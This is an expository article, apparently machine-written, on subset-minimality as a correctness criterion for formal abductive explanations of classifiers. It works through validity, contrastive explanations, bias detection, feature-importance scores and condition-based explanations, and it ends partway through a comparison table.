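# Subset-minimality as a correctness criterion for formal feature-based explanations

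## What makes an explanation valid and what makes it minimal

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and declined. A formal explanation of one such decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. To prove the guarantee, a solver, also called an oracle, searches all possible inputs for one that shares the listed values but gets a different class. The explanation is valid only if no such input exists.

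Research on these explanations began in 2018 and is called formal, logic-based or symbolic explainability. Its founders wanted an alternative to popular methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which use samples of a model's behaviour to estimate which features matter. Those estimates can be wrong. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

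The definition has two conditions, validity and minimality, and a tool's explanation can fail either. An invalid explanation is wrong about the model, while one that is valid but not minimal is correct but includes unnecessary features. Researchers disagree about whether to call the second case an error. In 2025 some of them published an evaluation of the explanation tool PyXAI, and PyXAI's developers replied that the evaluators had used the wrong definition.

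### Classifier, feature space, instance

A classifier's features are numbered from 1 to m. Each feature has a domain, which is the set of values it can take, such as yes and no, a list of categories, or a range of numbers. The feature space, written 𝔽, is the set of all possible inputs, with one value for each feature. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of 𝔽. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) adds the usual condition that κ must not be constant. If every input got the same class, the empty set would explain every prediction. The instance is the input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) whose class κ(v) needs explaining.

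The examples throughout use one small classifier from *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a conference talk. The talk presented it as a decision tree, a model that tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch. The classifier has four features, each 0 or 1, so the feature space holds 16 inputs. If x₁ = 1, the class equals x₃. If x₁ = 0, the class is 1 when x₂ or x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (0,0,1,1), which has class 1 because x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1.

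### Validity

Let X be a set of features. X is a valid explanation of v when

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v).

A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation (WAXp) if every input that agrees with the instance on the features in X gets the same class as the instance. "Weak" means that X need not be minimal.

In the example, {1,2} would be a valid explanation if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 were enough to guarantee class 1. The input (0,0,1,0) has both values but gets class 0, because neither x₂ nor x₄ is 1. One such counterexample is enough to make an explanation invalid. The set {1,4} is valid because when x₁ = 0, the class depends only on x₂ and x₄, and x₄ = 1 guarantees class 1.

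Validity is monotonic, and much of the later material depends on this property. Adding features to a valid set leaves it valid, because fewer inputs then agree with the instance and all of them already had the right class. By the same reasoning, removing features from an invalid set leaves it invalid. The set of all features is always valid, because no other input agrees with the instance on every feature. A tool that always returned the whole input would therefore pass any test of validity. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a query language for explanations, uses this case to distinguish validity from minimality. In the classifier it discusses, the complete instance (1,1,1,1) is a weak abductive explanation of itself but not an abductive explanation.

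### Minimality

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a valid explanation with no valid proper subset. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) justifies the minimality requirement by Occam's razor, one of several reasons people give for it.

Read literally, the definition requires checking every proper subset of X, and a set of 20 features has more than a million of them. Because of monotonicity, it is enough to check the subsets that leave out a single feature, which takes 20 checks for 20 features. If any proper subset of X is valid, adding back the missing features until only one is absent gives another valid set. So X is an AXp exactly when X is valid and removing any single feature makes it invalid. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) states the definition in this form for practical use.

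A valid explanation that is not subset-minimal is redundant, because at least one feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. The example has only 16 feature sets, few enough to classify them all.

| Status | Feature sets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid (8 sets) | ∅, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | (0,0,1,0) agrees with the instance on features 1, 2 and 3 and gets class 0 |
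| Invalid (2 sets) | {4}, {2,4} | (1,0,0,1) agrees with the instance on features 2 and 4 and gets class 0 |
| Valid but redundant (4 sets) | {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,3,4} | Each contains a smaller valid set |
| AXp (2 sets) | {1,4}, {3,4} | Valid, and removing either feature lets in a counterexample |

Ten sets are invalid, four are redundant and two are AXps. The set {3,4} is an AXp even though the tree never tests feature 3 when classifying this instance, because an AXp depends on the function the tree computes, not on the path taken through the tree. When x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, the class is 1 for either value of x₁. If x₁ = 1, the classifier returns x₃, which is 1, and if x₁ = 0, x₄ = 1 is enough to give class 1.

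### Two ways of being redundant

Tracing the instance through the tree, which tests x₁, then x₂, then x₄, gives the set {1,2,4}. This explanation is valid, but feature 2 is redundant because when x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, the class is 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1.

Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it occurs in every AXp of the instance, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. In the example, feature 4 is necessary, features 1 and 3 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant. These labels can differ between instances of the same classifier. For the input (0,1,1,0), which also gets class 1, the AXps are {1,2} and {2,3}, so feature 2 is necessary and feature 4 is irrelevant.

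Irrelevant features can make up most of an explanation. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey describes a published decision tree for tic-tac-toe in which the path for one instance tests five features, but the only AXp has two, so the other three are irrelevant. The survey also reports a proof that the number of irrelevant features in a path can grow arbitrarily large as the total number of features grows, which is a problem for the view that a decision tree is its own explanation.

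The set {1,3,4} is redundant in a different way, since all three of its features are relevant. Removing either feature 1 or feature 3 leaves a valid set, {3,4} or {1,4}, but removing both leaves {4}, which is invalid. Neither feature can therefore be singled out as superfluous, whereas in {1,2,4} the superfluous feature is 2. The full set {1,2,3,4} has both faults, because it contains the irrelevant feature 2 and needs only one of features 1 and 3.

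A search for irrelevant features would therefore find nothing to remove from {1,3,4}. Such a search can also be much harder than checking for redundancy. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the class, and a computer can check validity quickly for many such models. Yet Huang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Someone who only needs to know whether a given set is redundant can skip the relevance test and try removing each feature in turn.

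### Contrastive explanations and the link between the two

An AXp answers the question why the classifier chose this class. One can also ask why it did not choose another, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, gave that question a formal answer of the same kind. A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation when

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

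A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a subset-minimal set of features Y such that changing only features in Y can change the class. In the example, {4} is a CXp because switching x₄ to 0 gives (0,0,1,0), which has class 0. The other CXp is {1,3}. Changing both x₁ and x₃ gives (1,0,0,1), which has class 0, but changing x₁ alone gives (1,0,1,1) and changing x₃ alone gives (0,0,0,1), both of which have class 1.

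These are the two counterexamples from the table, and they coincide for a general reason. A set X is invalid when some input agrees with the instance on X but gets a different class. This means that changing only features outside X can change the class, which is possible exactly when those features include a whole CXp. So X is valid exactly when it contains at least one feature from every CXp. A set that shares an element with every member of a collection is a hitting set of that collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set.

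Building on Raymond Reiter's work of the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the AXps of an instance are the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. In the example, a set that hits both CXps, {4} and {1,3}, must contain 4 and either 1 or 3, so the AXps are {1,4} and {3,4}. In the other direction, feature 4 alone hits both AXps, and any set that hits them without 4 must contain both 1 and 3. Feature 2 appears in no AXp and no CXp. In general, a feature occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp.

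The theorem is useful for checking explanations found by eye. The 2020 paper gives the example of a small tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. For a short book by a known author that starts a new thread, the prediction is "reads", and Ignatiev and colleagues conclude by inspecting the tree that {short, new thread} is the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} is also one. By the paper's rules, a short book in a follow-up thread is skipped only if the author is unknown, so these two features guarantee "reads", and removing either one loses the guarantee. The theorem gives both explanations, because the CXps {length} and {thread, author} have two minimal hitting sets, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

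### Where the notions come from, and their names

Two groups arrived at the definition independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that compute a probability and return a positive decision when it reaches a threshold. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same decisions without computing probabilities, and derived explanations from the diagram. Their PI-explanation is a set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other features take, when no proper subset of them does. PI stands for prime implicant, the term in logic for a combination of conditions that guarantees a formula is true and no longer does so if any one condition is removed.

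Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, started from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In their method, the hypotheses are the statements "feature i has value vᵢ", the background theory is a logical encoding of the model, and the observation is the predicted class. An explanation is then a minimal set of hypotheses that, together with the theory, entails the observation. The method requires only a model that can be written as constraints and a solver that can handle them, with no need for a compiled diagram. They tested it on neural networks.

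Marques-Silva confirms in *Trustable Explainable AI* that the two definitions, though reached differently, are equivalent. Both require an explanation to be sufficient for the prediction and subset-minimal. A third name for the same thing is "sufficient reason".

Not all works define these terms the same way. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a study of how hard explanations are to compute, calls any valid set an "abductive explanation" and adds minimality as a separate requirement of particular problems. Under that definition, {1,2,4} is an abductive explanation of the example, but in all the other works named here it is only a weak one. Shih and colleagues informally introduce PI-explanations as the "smallest" sufficient subset, though their formal definition requires only that no proper subset of the explanation is sufficient. Anyone judging a tool therefore has to check which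 definition its makers adopted.

### Minimal does not mean smallest

A valid explanation is cardinality-minimal if no valid explanation has fewer features. Every cardinality-minimal explanation is subset-minimal, because a valid proper subset would have fewer features, but a subset-minimal explanation may not be cardinality-minimal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows this with the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" and the instance (1,1,1). Both {1} and {2,3} are AXps, but only {1} is cardinality-minimal. The set {2,3} is still subset-minimal because removing either feature breaks the guarantee, and the shorter explanation {1} is not a subset of it. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses a separate term, minimum-size abductive explanation, for the shortest explanations.

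The four-feature example does not show the difference, since both of its AXps have two members. Shih and colleagues give a more realistic example, a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant whose estimated probability is at least 0.5. An applicant with all four features has three AXps. Work experience and good grades suffice, with a probability of 0.91 even if the other two answers are no. Work experience, first application and exam also suffice, at 0.56, as do first application, exam and grades, at 0.61. When the answer on grades is no, changing any one of the three features in the 0.56 set to no lowers the probability to 0.26 or less.

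The number of alternative AXps rises quickly with the number of features. Shih and colleagues studied a classifier that infers a US House member's party from 16 votes. They counted 30 AXps for one correctly classified Republican, and the two shortest used nine votes each.

Finding a smallest explanation also takes far more computation. According to Ignatiev and colleagues (2018), finding one subset-minimal explanation takes one solver call per feature, while finding a cardinality-minimal one can take exponentially many. They named cardinality-minimal explanations as a main goal but called subset-minimal ones more relevant in practice for this reason. If a tool is specified to return an AXp and returns "work experience, first application, exam" for the admitted applicant, its answer is correct even though a two-feature explanation exists.

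## Why a valid explanation with an unneeded feature is counted as wrong

The set {1,2,4} is valid in the four-feature example, so returning it implies nothing false about the classifier. It is still counted as wrong because validity requires little and because of how people use explanations, for example to test a classifier for bias or to count how often each feature appears.

### Validity is too easy to achieve

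Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, use the name "trivial explainer" for a tool that always returns the whole input. It passes every test of validity, but they describe it as "definitely not useful for users". A tool that adds fewer unneeded features would pass too. If two features out of 20 guarantee a class, a tool can add any number of the other 18 and its explanation will still be valid.

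Minimality rules these answers out. The whole input is then a correct explanation only if every feature in it is needed. This happens in an example from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), where a classifier with three yes-or-no features gives a positive decision when the third is "yes" and the first two are equal. For the input with three "yes" values, changing any one feature changes the decision, so the only AXp is the whole input.

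The argument assumes that the whole input is always valid. This is true of tables, where every input has the same features, but not of all data. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs and strings, where an explanation is a part of the input, such as a subgraph or a run of words. The part is sufficient if every input containing it gets the same class. But one complete input can be part of another. If the text "great" is positive and the text "not great" is negative, then "great" has no sufficient explanation, not even the whole text.

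Weinbauer and colleagues call an input of this kind a co-bound. They proved that a tool can give every input a sufficient explanation exactly when there are no co-bounds. They found co-bounds in nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text that they searched. In one sentiment dataset, 21% of the inputs were co-bounds. In an enzyme dataset, only 2.2% were, but removing all the conflicts would mean changing the class of 82% of the inputs. For data like these, no tool can always give a valid explanation. Validity is trivial to achieve only when all inputs have the same fixed set of features, as they do in most research on AXps.

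Many evaluations of explanations for graphs and text use a weaker test, which Weinbauer and colleagues call deletion sufficiency. An explanation passes if the class stays the same when parts of the input outside the explanation are deleted. The whole input always passes, and for some classes a nearly empty explanation does too. Deleting parts of a graph that has no cycles never creates a cycle, so a single node passes as an explanation of why the graph has none. Requiring minimality would not help here, because it favours explanations that contain as little as the test allows, so it is useful only alongside a strong enough form of validity.

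### Unneeded features and false alarms about bias

People tend to read the features in an explanation as the ones that mattered. This is a particular problem with protected features, such as sex or race, which should play no part in a decision. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They proved two results about AXps:

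- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its AXps contains a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has an AXp that contains a protected feature.

Minimality is needed to prove that a classifier is biased if any of its AXps contains a protected feature. Removing the protected features from such an AXp leaves an invalid set, because the AXp was minimal. Some input therefore agrees with the remaining features but gets a different class. Changing that input's protected features to the AXp's values makes it agree with the whole AXp, so it gets the original class. The input before and after the change differs only in protected features but gets different classes, so the classifier is biased.

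If the explanation is redundant, the set left after removing a feature may still be valid, and then there is no counterexample to start from. Suppose a lender approves a loan exactly when income is high and debt is low. Its decision tree tests the applicant's sex first, then applies the same two tests in both branches. For a woman with high income and low debt, the path through the tree gives {sex, income, debt}. This set is valid, but the only AXp is {income, debt}. An auditor who mistook the path for an AXp would conclude that the classifier is biased, although sex never affects the result. Mistaking the set of all input features for an AXp would make every classifier with a protected feature look biased.

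A redundant explanation can even suggest a bias in the wrong direction. One of Darwiche and Hirth's examples is a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two AXps, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The first contains no protected feature, so the decision is unbiased, while the second shows that the classifier is biased. A tool could also return "good grades, passed the exam, female", which is valid but redundant. A reader might conclude that the college favours women, when it favours men.

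The argument is weaker for single decisions. An auditor who sees only {grades, hometown} might wrongly call Lisa's admission biased, even though this explanation is minimal. The auditor could also more simply check whether the set of all unprotected features is valid, without finding a minimal explanation. If it is valid, no change to the protected features can alter the decision.

Redundancy cannot hide a biased decision either. Every valid explanation contains an AXp, so if all the AXps contain a protected feature, every valid explanation does too. In the same example, Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His AXps are {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}, so his admission is biased. An invalid explanation can hide this bias, as {grades} would by making the decision look fair.

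### Lost generality

An explanation of one decision also applies to other inputs. In the four-feature example, {1,4} guarantees class 1 for the four inputs with x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1. Adding feature 2 limits the guarantee to the two inputs that also have x₂ = 0. Each unneeded yes-or-no feature halves the number of inputs covered, so ten of them would reduce it about a thousandfold.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, treats an explanation as an abstraction of the instance that should be as general as possible while still guaranteeing the decision. He applies this idea to ranges of values as well as to whole features. The allowed conditions must be restricted, because the most general condition that guarantees a class is the definition of the class, which is the same for every instance in it. One solution is to allow only conditions built from the instance's own values with "and"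 and "or". The most general condition of this kind is the complete reason, which Darwiche and Hirth define as all the AXps joined by "or". In the four-feature example, it is "x₄ = 1, and either x₁ = 0 or x₃ = 1", which covers six inputs, two more than either AXp alone.

If generality were all that mattered, subset-minimality would not be a strict enough criterion. When all features are yes-or-no, an AXp with fewer features covers more inputs. For the university applicant with three AXps, "work experience, good grades" covers four of the 16 possible applicants, while "work experience, first application, exam" covers two. Only the shorter explanation would then be correct, though both are subset-minimal.

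A longer AXp still differs from a redundant explanation. The longer AXp adds information because it covers an applicant with poor grades whom the shorter one does not. The set {1,4} covers every input that the redundant set {1,2,4} covers, plus two more.

### Counting features across explanations

Some methods combine many explanations into a score for each feature. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) defines a feature's score as the share of the instance's AXps that contain it. In the four-feature example, the AXps are {1,4} and {3,4}, so features 1 to 4 score 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. These scores change if the count includes all six valid sets.

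| Feature | Share of AXps | Share of valid sets | Banzhaf score | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 (irrelevant) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

Feature 2 has no effect on the guarantee, yet half of the valid sets contain it. The same is true of any irrelevant feature. Adding or removing such a feature always leaves a valid set valid, so the valid sets form pairs that differ only in that feature. A relevant feature always scores above 1/2, because at least one valid set becomes invalid without it. Someone who knew this could treat a score of 1/2 as the zero point.

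That correction works only with a complete list of valid sets, but a tool normally returns just one or a few explanations. If it returned {1,2,4} and {2,3,4}, feature 2 would score 1, the same as feature 4, which is necessary. The score would then depend on which unneeded features the tool had left in.

In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) use redundant sets safely by borrowing a method from the study of voting power, which measures how often a voter is critical to a winning coalition. They treat a valid set as a winning coalition and call a feature critical if the set becomes invalid without it. Feature 1 is critical in {1,4} and {1,2,4}, but not in {1,3,4} or {1,2,3,4}. Feature 2 is not critical in any valid set.

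The last two columns of the table are scores of this kind. The Banzhaf score is the number of sets in which a feature is critical, divided by eight, the number of sets that contain it. The Shapley score weights the critical sets differently depending on their size, so that the scores of all the features add up to 1. Létoffé and colleagues require a score to be nonzero exactly when a feature is relevant, and both scores meet this requirement. The calculation includes redundant sets, but it still tests whether each feature could be left out.

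Using only AXps does not guarantee a sensible ranking either. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with three AXps: {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Feature 1 guarantees the class by itself but appears in only one AXp, while features 2 to 5 appear in two and so score twice as much. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers another index from voting theory, the Deegan-Packel index, which divides the credit for each AXp equally among its members. Feature 1 then scores 1/3, and features 2 to 5 score 2/15 each.

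Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* that invalid sets can carry information too. In their example with three features, the AXps are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, so each feature appears equally often. But of the seven counterexamples that change as few features as possible, four change features 1 and 3, two change 2 and 3, and one changes 1 and 2. Their scores reflect how many of these counterexamples each feature helps to exclude. The Shapley version gives 5/6 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3. Minimality keeps irrelevant features out of a count, but a list of AXps leaves out some of what one might want to know about the relevant ones.

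### Older versions of the requirement

Philosophers faced the same problem when defining scientific explanation. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. Wesley Salmon objected with the case of a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, this man takes them, and so he does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are irrelevant because he would not become pregnant without them either.

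Deleting unneeded premises would not solve Salmon's problem. The law in the argument is about men who take the pills, so the conclusion no longer follows if we delete the premise that this man takes them. The argument needs a more general law, that no man becomes pregnant. A formal explanation avoids this difficulty because the whole classifier takes the place of the law. If the classifier predicts "not pregnant" for every man, then removing the pills from {sex, pills} leaves {sex}, which is still valid, so the pills were unnecessary.

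Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) relies on minimality to define a cause. In its main example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. The short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together. Mackie specifies that the set contains "no redundant factors", since otherwise it could also include the colour of the front door. A cause is typically what Mackie calls an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

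Mackie also discusses an event that has two sufficient conditions. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops an important catch. Either of these would have been enough to lose the match, and the injury led to both. In the four-feature example, feature 4 is like the injury, because both AXps contain it, while features 1 and 3 are like the two alternatives. On Mackie's account, the injury caused the defeat, but neither alternative would normally count as a cause, because the other was also present. The definition of an AXp is more permissive, since {1,4} is correct even though feature 3 could replace feature 1. Mackie adds that whether a condition is minimal can depend on how finely one divides the factors. The same problem arises when a tool divides a feature into several conditions.

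Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made minimality a separate clause in their definition of an actual cause. No proper subset of a proposed cause may satisfy the other clauses. If a dropped match caused a forest fire, the minimality clause prevents "a dropped match and a sneeze" from counting as the cause.

Reiter's theory of diagnosis has a similar requirement, since it defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would be consistent with what the system did. If the theory describes only how working components behave, then assuming that every component has failed is consistent with any observation. Without minimality, that assumption would always be a diagnosis, just as the whole input is always a valid explanation. Marques-Silva connects AXps to minimal contradictory sets in logic. The instance's values, the model and the statement that the class is different cannot all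 be true together, and an AXp is a minimal selection of those values that still produces the contradiction.

### Which axioms require minimality

Another way to judge the requirement is to list the properties a good explainer should have and check which ones conflict. Amgoud and colleagues did this for explainers that look for counterexamples in a sample of inputs instead of the whole feature space. The table compares three explainers that do not depend on the sample. One returns all the valid sets, another returns all the AXps, and the third returns only the whole input.

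| Axiom | Requirement | All valid sets | All AXps | Whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Use only values from the instance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Validity | Return nothing that the sample contradicts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success | Return at least one explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | Never give compatible explanations for different classes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Keep every explanation when the sample grows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
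| Counter-monotonicity | Add no explanation when the sample grows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreducibility | Removing any feature lets in a counterexample from the sample | No | No | No |
| Strong irreducibility | Removing any feature lets in a counterexample from the feature space | No | Yes | No |
| Completeness | Return every set that the sample does not contradict | No | No | No |
| Strong completeness | Return every valid set | Yes | No | No |

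Only the two irreducibility axioms require minimality. Strong irreducibility is also the only axiom on the list that AXps satisfy and the whole input does not, which makes the first argument for minimality precise. Without it, no axiom on the list would give a reason to prefer a tool that finds AXps over one that returns the whole input. Similarly, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) includes an explainer that always gives the same uninformative answer yet satisfies every axiom except Success.

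Strong irreducibility and strong completeness cannot both hold, because a tool that returns every valid set must return the redundant ones. Over the whole feature space, strong completeness is the only property that minimality rules out. With only a sample, minimality conflicts with more properties, since Amgoud and colleagues proved that no explainer can then satisfy feasibility, success, coherence and irreducibility together.

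Amgoud and colleagues illustrate how minimal explanations can conflict with a dataset of 101 animals described by 16 features. "Gives milk" is a minimal explanation for classifying the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is one for classifying the crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but an animal that did would fit both explanations, which are for different classes. They also found an explanation of the antelope that could not conflict with any other, and it uses 14 of the 16 features. Features that seem unneeded in a sample may therefore be needed to prevent conflicts on inputs outside it. This calls for care about minimality when a tool checks only a sample, but it does not apply to a feature that is redundant over the whole feature space.

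Amgoud and colleagues require the explainers they study to satisfy feasibility and validity. They call irreducibility important, but they also study explainers without it. They therefore give validity priority over minimality.

### Objections

A redundant explanation does less harm than an invalid one. Someone who relies on {1,2,4} will be right about every input it covers, while someone who relies on {1,2} will be wrong about (0,0,1,0). Darwiche and Hirth call an approximation of an AXp optimistic if it is a proper subset of an AXp and pessimistic if it is a proper superset. An optimistic approximation covers some inputs that have a different prediction, while a pessimistic one is valid but covers fewer inputs than the AXp does. A pessimistic approximation is also easier to repair, because it already contains the AXp. This is a good reason to distinguish the two errors, and a redundant explanation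 may be good enough where only the guarantee matters.

Minimal explanations are not always short or clear. In one of Darwiche's examples, a decision tree uses age and body mass index, and the patient is 42 with an index of 28. After the tree's thresholds divide each feature into ranges, the only AXp contains both features, so it repeats the whole instance. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) notes that people choose among possible explanations by criteria such as simplicity, necessity and sufficiency, and it treats minimality, by subset or by size, as one way to define simplicity. A preference for simple explanations gives some support to leaving out unneeded features, but it does not show that an extra feature misleads people or that they would find every AXp simple.

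An instance may also have many AXps, and the definition does not determine which one to show. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes choosing the best one for a user as a challenge for the field. Showing only one AXp can mislead. Someone who sees only {1,4} may think that changing x₁ would change the class, but the input (1,0,1,1) still gets class 1 because x₃ = 1. For this reason, Darwiche and Hirth say a decision was made "because" of a set of features only when that set is the decision's only AXp.

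Even a list of several AXps can mislead if it is incomplete. Darwiche and Hirth note that some algorithms find only enough AXps to describe the classifier's behaviour. In their example, a classifier gives a positive decision if X and Z are true, or if Y is true and Z is false. When all three are true, the AXps are {X,Z} and {X,Y}, but such an algorithm may miss {X,Y}. Every AXp on the list would then contain Z, so if Z were a protected feature, the decision would look biased when it was not. Minimality prevents false alarms caused by unneeded features, but not this one, which is caused by a missing AXp.

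Finally, a person may want an extra feature as corroboration. The set {1,3,4} is redundant, but it contains two separate grounds for the decision. If the recorded value of x₁ were wrong, x₃ and x₄ would still guarantee class 1. Some methods collect every relevant feature in one set, which here would be {1,3,4}. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) reports that in practice such sets are much larger than AXps.

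This objection does not justify including feature 2 in {1,2,4}, because feature 2 corroborates nothing. Even for {1,3,4}, the bare set does not show which features are alternatives and which are necessary, so a reader could easily think that all three are required. Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason keeps the extra feature and makes its role clear. For example, their applicant Greg passed the entrance exam, had applied before and had work experience. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and either had applied before or had work experience.

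## Choosing what minimality is measured over

An explanation is minimal when removing any part loses the guarantee. In the definitions above, the parts are features and the guarantee covers every input in the feature space. Some tools use other parts, such as the individual tests inside a decision tree, and some guarantee the class only for inputs that could occur in practice. An explanation can be minimal under one choice and redundant under another, so an evaluator has to settle which parts and which inputs count before trying to remove anything.

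### Features or conditions

A feature-based explanation fixes features at the instance's exact values. If a lender's model approves an applicant with an income of $33,000, the explanation {income} means "income = $33,000" and guarantees nothing about someone who earns $34,000. Tree-based models instead test conditions such as "income above $30,000", and many conditions can involve the same feature.

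PyXAI builds its explanations from these conditions, and its documentation page *Sufficient Reasons* defines a sufficient reason as a subset-minimal set of the instance's conditions that guarantees the class. Conditions can far outnumber features. In an example from PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons*, a forest of 100 trees uses 14 features of credit applicants but contains 1,473 conditions. One explanation has 473 conditions but involves only nine features.

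An explanation that is minimal over conditions may be redundant over features. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income above 30, and anyone with an income above 20 who also has a permanent job. An applicant earns 33 and has a permanent job. The set {income above 20, permanent job} guarantees approval, and both conditions are needed, because the lender declines someone who earns 25 without a permanent job and someone who earns 10 with one. But in the corresponding set of features, {income, job}, job is redundant, because an income of exactly 33 guarantees approval by itself.

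An explanation can also be minimal over features but not over conditions. If a model approves only when income is above 20 and also above 30, the set {income above 20, income above 30} contains an unneeded condition, since any income above 30 is also above 20. Over features, the same explanation is {income}, which has no unneeded part.

Converting a valid set of conditions into features always preserves validity, because the instance's exact values make all those conditions true. An evaluator can therefore test validity after converting a tool's conditions into features. But if the converted set is redundant, the tool may still have met its own definition of minimality. The 2025 dispute over PyXAI was also about which definition to apply.

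### Sets of values

An explanation can also be built from features but allow several values for each. *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, by Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, starts from an AXp and gives each of its features a set of values that includes the instance's own. These sets form an inflated explanation if every input whose values for these features lie in the sets gets the instance's class, and adding any other value to a set would break that guarantee.

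In one example, a list of rules predicts accident risk from three age groups and six car colours. For a young driver with a red car, the only AXp contains both features, so it repeats the whole instance. The inflated explanation is "junior or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car", which covers eight of the 18 possible inputs instead of one.

Removing a feature is the same as allowing all its values, but an explanation can still contain an unneeded feature when no more values can be added to it. In the lender example, {income above 20, permanent job} cannot be widened, yet {income, job} is not an AXp. Starting from an AXp avoids this problem. Izza and colleagues suggest that the method could instead start from all the features and drop those whose sets grow to include every value, leaving an AXp. This fails in the lender example if the method widens income first, because it then stops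 at {income above 20, permanent job}.

For numerical features, the method widens an interval in steps whose size the user chooses. In another example, a student gets a B if the final score is at least 7 and below 9. The score is the higher of the project mark and a combined mark for a quiz, an exam and homework. The inflated explanation allows quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8. A project mark of 8.9 would still guarantee a B, so an evaluator who used finer steps would report a fault that comes only from the step size.

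One instance can have many inflated explanations. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, score each one and look for the highest score. The score can be the share of the feature space that the explanation covers. Their example is a model that predicts a high risk of disease for patients aged at least 60 who weigh at least 80 kg. Ages range from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kg. The most general explanation for a high-risk patient is "age 60 to 80, weight 80 to 150". It covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, so it scores about 23%.

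The score can also use the share of the training data in each interval, which may favour a different explanation. Both versions multiply the shares for the separate features, so the second equals the true share of training examples covered only if the features are independent.

### Coverage

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by the inputs they cover. A valid explanation is coverage-based if no other valid explanation covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more.

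PyXAI's documentation illustrates this with a forest that approves a loan if income is above 20, if income is above 30, or if the applicant has a permanent position. An applicant who earns 33 and has a permanent position meets all three conditions, and each is a subset-minimal explanation. But {income above 30} is not coverage-based, because {income above 20} covers the same people and also those who earn 25.

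"More general" therefore has three meanings.

| Explanation | Parts | When one explanation is more general than another |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | Features, each with a set of values | It allows every value the other allows, and at least one more |
| Most general | Features, each with a set of values | It has a higher score |
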